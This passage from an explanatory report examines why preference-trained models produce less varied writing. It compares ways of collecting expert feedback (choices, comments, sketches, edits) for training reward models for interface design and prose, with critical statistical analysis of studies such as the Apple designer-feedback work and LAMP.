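$$\pi^*(y\mid x) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)^{\gamma}, \qquad \gamma = 1+\frac{\alpha}{\beta}$$

An exponent above 1 makes common outputs more common. If the base model writes two equally good stories in a ratio of 60 to 40, an exponent of 2 changes the split to 69 to 31.

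The estimates of α, 0.57 and 0.65, are based on the average log-probability per token (a word or part of a word), but the formula uses the total for the whole text. For a text of 200 tokens, α must therefore be divided by 200. With β = 0.1, the lower estimate then gives an exponent of 1.03, which leaves the split at about 60 to 40. Without the division, the exponent would be 6.7 and the split 94 to 6. A weaker penalty or a shorter text would raise the exponent. The bias could still contribute to the loss of variety, but these numbers don't establish it as the main cause.

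One of several other possible explanations comes from *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment*, which attributes a model's overweighting of majority opinions to the way training penalises drift from the original model. A modest majority among raters and a weak penalty are enough to produce this effect, even if raters have no preference for the familiar.

The examples that models imitate before preference training also affect how varied their writing is. *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* (2026) cites work by Hamilton and Mimno, who traced one open model's tendency to write about lighthouses and a man named Elias to 3,053 stories in its later training data. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) reports that some model families lose most of their variety while imitating examples, and others during preference training. It also reports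 that some models produce more varied writing than the human writing they should match.

*Is the Judge Its Twin?* (Nik Khah and Bahreini, September 2026) tested two small open model families, OLMo-2 and Zephyr, at each stage of training. Seven versions of the models wrote 1,389 very short stories, and the study measured how predictable each story was to the other family's base model. After training on examples, stories were 9% more predictable per token for OLMo-2 and 25% for Zephyr. Preference training then added nothing by this measure, though the stories were more predictable to each family's own final model. In these two families, therefore, the general loss of surprise came before any preference data was used.

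Nik Khah and Bahreini also had the models judge 200 pairs of stories by the other model family. Training didn't increase any judge's preference for the more predictable story by even one percentage point, although with only ten prompts they can't rule out an increase of about five points on the most unequal pairs. This is evidence about models as judges, and nobody has yet asked people to choose between stories of equal quality that differ in predictability.

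Zhang and colleagues' remedy is to ask a model for five answers at once, with the probability of each, instead of one answer at a time. This does not change the preference data. On a scale from 0 to 100 for difference in meaning, the method raised the average variety of stories from 22.2 to 34.7 and of jokes from 30.0 to 62.5. Much of the gain comes from asking for several answers at once, which gave 29.6 for stories and 58.8 for jokes without the probabilities.

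Raters also judged variety directly, scoring how different two outputs by the same method were, from 1 (very similar) to 4 (very dissimilar). Jokes that models wrote one at a time averaged 1.83, and those from the new method averaged 3.01. For stories, the averages were 2.74 and 3.06. Developers could include variety in preference data by showing raters two sets of five stories and asking which set they would rather have. Raters would have to read ten stories for each judgment, so a developer may be able to collect only a few hundred of these alongside the ordinary pairs.

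## Asking experts to comment, sketch or edit instead of choosing

A vote for one of two screens doesn't record what was wrong with the rejected one, and designers often disagree even about that choice. Researchers at Apple therefore tried collecting the kinds of feedback designers give at work. In *Improving User Interface Generation Models from Designer Feedback*, 21 of the company's designers spent 10.5 minutes on each of four tasks. The tasks were choosing the better of two screens, commenting on a single screen, drawing boxes on a screen and attaching notes to them, and revising a screen in the design program Sketch. The designers estimated that they spend about a third of their working time revising and 9% on anything like ranking.

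The screens came from Qwen2.5-Coder 32B, an open coding model, which wrote 32 web pages for each of about 200 descriptions. UIClip, the small scoring model that *DesignPref* also used, selected the eight highest-scoring pages from each set of 32, so the designers saw few obviously bad screens.

A reward model needs pairs, so the researchers converted everything into pairs:

- **Choices.** The chosen screen beats the other one.
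- **Comments.** Qwen2.5-Coder received the page's code with the designer's comments and rewrote the page. The rewritten page beats the original.
- **Sketches.** The model rewrote the page in the same way, but each note came with the piece of code for the area that the designer had marked.
- **Revisions.** The designer's own version beats the original.

Only the first method involves a comparison. In the other three, the researchers assumed that the changed screen was better. To check the labels, six members of the research team judged a sample of pairs without knowing which method had produced them or which screen was supposed to win:

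| Method | Pairs collected | Time per pair | Judges agreed with the label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choices | 1,063 | 12 seconds | 49.2% |
| Comments | 152 | 87 seconds | 57.3% |
| Sketches | 181 | 73 seconds | 63.6% |
| Revisions | 64 | 3 minutes 27 seconds | 76.1% |

Sketching was faster than commenting because designers could point at a problem without having to describe where it was. The notes they wrote when sketching were half as long as their comments, and they made more of them per screen (2.7 against 1.9). They also tended to request specific changes in these notes, such as larger text, while their comments were more often general, such as "the screen has poor information hierarchy", which a coding model may not be able to fix. A newer model might, so the figures for comments and sketches partly depend on how well Qwen2.5-Coder could edit.

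### Easier pairs or better labels

The researchers use agreement as a proxy for data quality, and suggest that giving designers more control reduces noise in the labels. But the pairs differ in difficulty. Each revision pair compares a screen with a version in which its worst faults have been fixed. Each choice pair contained two screens that had both passed the filter, so the researchers expected lower agreement. When designers compared unfiltered screens in *DesignPref*, two designers agreed 62.4% of the time, so choosing doesn't always produce chance-level agreement.

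The percentages also measure slightly different things. The label on a revision is fixed in advance, so 76.1% is how often a judge preferred the revised screen. Choices are labeled with one designer's opinion, which may be unusual. If 76.1% of people preferred the same screen in every choice pair, a designer and a judge would agree on only 63.6% of those pairs (0.761² + 0.239²). Choices would then score about 12 points lower than revisions even if both kinds of pair were equally clear. This accounts for a good part of the actual 27-point gap, but not all of it.

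The team made 695 judgments. If these were split evenly among the four methods, as the overall agreement of 61.7% suggests, each percentage has a margin of error of six or seven points, so the gap between comments and sketches could easily be due to chance. The margin is probably wider for revisions, because there were only 64 and the judges must have seen many of the same pairs more than once.

Another weakness is that the judges belonged to the research team. They didn't know which screen was supposed to win, but anyone who sees two nearly identical screens can tell that one has been edited. Outside designers would have been better judges. A fairer test would collect several votes on every pair and compare the methods only on pairs that divided people about equally.

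Even then, the most reliable labels might not be the most useful. The paper warns against pairing a strong model's output with a weak one's, because such pairs don't teach a model to detect subtle differences.

### What the trained models show

The researchers trained a separate reward model for each kind of feedback, starting from a version of UIClip that had not been trained on human preferences. About half of each model's training pairs were labeled by UIClip, so that the data included some of the poor screens that the filter had removed. Every model trained for the same number of steps, so by a rough calculation, each revision was used about 25 times and each choice once or twice.

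The reward models then scored almost 400,000 new pages by Qwen2.5-Coder. For each description, the generator learned to favour the highest-scoring page over another picked at random.

The same six team members compared the resulting models, along with the original generator and a version trained with UIClip alone. They made 405 comparisons, about 27 for each pair of models. The versions trained on sketches and on revisions both beat the original, and the sketch version did slightly better. The versions trained on comments and on choices did not differ significantly from the original.

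The researchers think sketches won because there were almost three times as many of them, which made up for their less accurate labels. That trade-off is plausible, but the lead over revisions wasn't statistically significant, so there may be no real difference to explain. A head-to-head result based on 27 comparisons has a margin of error of about 19 percentage points, and a model's average over all its 135 comparisons has a margin of about eight.

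The training result also does not independently confirm the earlier check on the labels. The judges had agreed with the designers' choices no more often than chance, so they might not have liked a generator's screens even if it had learned everything that could be learned from those choices. The generator trained on choices might have done better if 21 other designers had judged the final screens.

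In a second experiment, the reward model trained on sketches improved two other coding models, and one of them, Qwen3-Coder, then beat GPT-5. The paper credits the 181 sketches. However, UIClip had already improved the generator in the first experiment without any feedback from designers, and the second experiment had no version trained with UIClip alone. Some, possibly most, of the improvement may therefore have come from UIClip.

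### Edited paragraphs

Editing is a more natural way to collect judgments of prose, since many writers edit for a living. In *Can AI writing be salvaged?*, Chakrabarty, Laban and Wu (2024) had GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 70B write paragraphs of about 200 words from instructions based on published fiction, essays, and travel and food writing. Eighteen writers with formal training then rewrote whatever they thought needed it and labelled each change with one of seven faults: cliché, needless exposition, purple prose, poor sentence structure, lack of detail, awkward wording or inconsistent tense.

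The list of seven faults came from a pilot in which eight writers edited 200 paragraphs and described the problems in their own words. In the main study, only 10 of 8,035 edits needed a label outside the list. The researchers take this as a sign that the list is complete. But the writers had first studied examples of each fault, which may have taught them what to look for.

The resulting corpus, LAMP, first contained 1,057 paragraphs and later 1,282. In *AI-Slop to AI-Polish?*, Chakrabarty, Laban and Wu (2025) trained reward models on 1,000 pairs from LAMP, each made up of an original paragraph and its edited version. The best model learned both to pick the edited version and to predict the scores from 1 to 10 that the editors gave each paragraph before and after editing it.

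To test it, they assembled the Writing Quality Benchmark from five sets of comparisons. This table also shows the results of Pangram, the program that detects AI text, and OpenAI's o3:

| Test set | What the pairs contain | Who decided the winner | Reward model | Pangram | o3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic Mirror | Published authors and AI | Nobody, author assumed better | 99.8% | 100.0% | 67.7% |
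| Style Mimic | Famous authors and student imitators | Nobody, author assumed better | 67.3% | 47.3% | 67.5% |
| Art or Artifice | *New Yorker* and AI stories | Three experts | 80.6% | 72.6% | 85.4% |
| LAMP test set | Versions of one AI paragraph | Three writers | 72.6% | 56.5% | 41.4% |
| LM Arena | Two AI answers | Members of the public | 51.0% | 48.4% | 59.6% |
| Average | | | 74.3% | 65.0% | 64.3% |

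The paper counts the first four sets as labelled by experts, but experts compared the texts in only two of them, where the reward model averages 76.6%. The near-perfect score on Synthetic Mirror shows little about literary judgment, because a program that only detects AI text scores just as well. The 74.3% average gives each set equal weight, and accuracy over all 4,729 comparisons is about 70%.

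The LAMP test set is the most informative of the five. The detector does poorly on it, so the reward model must have learned something besides how to recognise AI text. However, the LAMP texts closely resemble the reward model's training data. The Art or Artifice set tests the model on other material, but it is small, with 72 different pairs from 12 prompts.

The reward model's accuracy on the public's votes is indistinguishable from chance. Chakrabarty and colleagues suggest this is because crowd labels are noisier. Noise can't be the whole explanation, since o3 predicted the same votes 59.6% of the time, well above chance. The public seems to have preferences that trained writers' edits don't capture, just as general readers and trained writers disagreed about literary imitations. The LM Arena answers can also be much longer than LAMP's paragraphs, and the reward model may not judge longer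 texts well.

In a further test, an editing model trained on LAMP wrote 20 edited versions of each of 100 AI drafts, and the researchers discarded those that the reward model scored below the draft. Nine professional writers then ranked the draft, a randomly chosen edit and the highest-scoring edit. The average ranks were 2.26, 2.09 and 1.58 respectively, where 1 is best.

Overall, the writers agreed with the reward model on 66% of pairs. A single writer agreed with it 55% of the time when its two scores differed by half a point or less, and 80% of the time when they differed by more than three points. This is better evidence than the benchmark average, because people who hadn't produced the training edits compared every text. The comparison also shows that editing by itself can achieve little, since the random edits barely improved on the drafts, even after the worst had been removed.

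### When the edited version isn't better

An expert's edit labels the revision as better than the original without a second opinion, and the Apple figures show how risky that is. Judges preferred the original screen to the designer's revision 24% of the time. They preferred the original 36% of the time when a model had rewritten the page from sketches, and 43% of the time when it had used comments. Some of those judges may have had unusual taste, but a reward model trained on such pairs learns to score every revision above its original.

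The evidence for LAMP is more encouraging. Chakrabarty and colleagues asked writers to rank versions of the same paragraph, and the writers largely preferred versions that other writers had edited. But an average preference doesn't show which individual edits made a paragraph worse. The scores that editors gave each paragraph before and after their own changes don't show this either, because someone who has just spent seven minutes improving a text will rarely decide that it was better before. The scores were also partly meant to motivate the editors by letting them see their progress.

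*AI-Slop to AI-Polish?* takes the assumption further. To teach the reward model about better writing than edited AI text, the researchers added 100 paragraphs by five award-winning authors, each scored 10, and 80 published paragraphs by writing students, each scored 7.5. They assigned these scores without having anyone rate the paragraphs. When prompts contained little detail, the retrained model gave writing by award-winning authors a median score of 8.9 and writing by AI models between 4.8 and 6.6. Most of those authors were not among the five used in training, so the model had learned something general, but the size of the gap partly reflects the scores the researchers chose.

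The assumption also hides disagreement. Suppose one designer turns a light screen dark and another turns a dark screen light. If they had compared the two styles directly, they would have cast opposite votes. As edits, both changes count as improvements, and the data doesn't show that the designers' tastes differ. The Apple researchers see an advantage here, which they call "agreeing to disagree". In their example, designers notice that a checkout screen makes the total cost hard to find. One highlights it with colour and another moves it somewhere more prominent. Both solutions can be right, and a vote between two generated screens might have offered neither. Counting both edits as improvements works well when designers agree on the fault, as they do here, but poorly when one wants to remove a feature that another likes.

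Edits are also limited by the text or screen the editor starts from. All seven LAMP faults concern how a paragraph is written. An editor can cut a cliché from a story about a lighthouse keeper, but comparing the original and edited versions won't show that the editor would have preferred a story about something else. A choice between two different stories can reveal that preference, but not the reason for it.

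### Spending a fixed number of expert hours

Each of the four tasks took the Apple designers about 3.7 hours in total. One way to compare what those hours bought is to ask how well the labels predict a new judge's choice. If each of *n* labels matches that choice with probability *a*, they carry roughly as much information as this number of perfect labels:

$$n\,(2a-1)^2$$

The rule gives a label at 50% no value, and it penalises noise heavily. The ranges below come from the margins of error estimated earlier:

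| Method | Labels | Equivalent perfect labels | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choices | 1,063 | 0 | 0–19 |
| Comments | 152 | 3 | 0–13 |
| Sketches | 181 | 13 | 3–31 |
| Revisions | 64 | 17 | 10–27 |

The ranges overlap too much to tell from the study which method yields the most per hour of a designer's time. The choice of pairs may matter more than the method. If the designers had agreed with the judges on 62.4% of choices, the rate at which designers agreed with each other in *DesignPref*, the same 3.7 hours would have produced the equivalent of about 65 perfect labels, far more than any of the four methods did.

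The rule leaves out an advantage of edits, which is that the two versions differ only where the editor changed something. When a rater picks one of two unrelated screens, the reward model needs many examples to learn whether the colours, the layout or the photograph decided the choice. An edit can also give the generating model an example better than anything it would have produced, while a choice only ranks outputs the model already produces. The same edits can be used in several ways, as in LAMP, where they trained both the reward models and the editing model that produced new versions.

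Edits to prose are also relatively cheap. A designer can compare two screens at a glance, but a judge of prose has to read both paragraphs, and reading is a large part of editing. LAMP's writers earned $100 for editing 25 paragraphs, which took about three hours, or $4 for each pair of original and edited paragraphs. The nine writers who ranked sets of three texts earned $100 for ten sets, or $3.33 for each pair of texts. Trained readers in the imitation study earned $7.50 per quality comparison, though they also had to explain their choices. These are rates of pay, not measured times, but there is no sign in them of the 16-fold productivity advantage that choosing had over editing for screens.

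A developer whose model still makes faults that experts agree on should therefore spend most of the budget on edits, especially for prose. Sketches are a reasonable compromise for screens if a coding model can reliably make the changes. Choices are more suitable once the outputs are good and the developer wants to know which style people prefer, provided that several people judge each pair. They are also still the best way to compare finished models.

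A developer should set aside some time to check the edits, whichever form of editing they use. At the speed of the Apple designers, three people could each compare all 64 revisions with the originals in about 40 minutes of combined work, against 3.7 hours for making the revisions. The developer could then drop the changes that made a screen worse and record those the three people disagreed about.

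Neither study of prose trained a reward model on the same writers' choices between unedited paragraphs, so neither tested whether edits work better than choices. A direct test would randomly assign experts to edit or choose for the same number of hours, starting from the same outputs, and train the same model on each set of labels. Other experts would then judge the results. An 80% chance of detecting a 55 to 45 preference between the two models would require about 800 independent judgments, compared with the 27 used to distinguish sketches from revisions.
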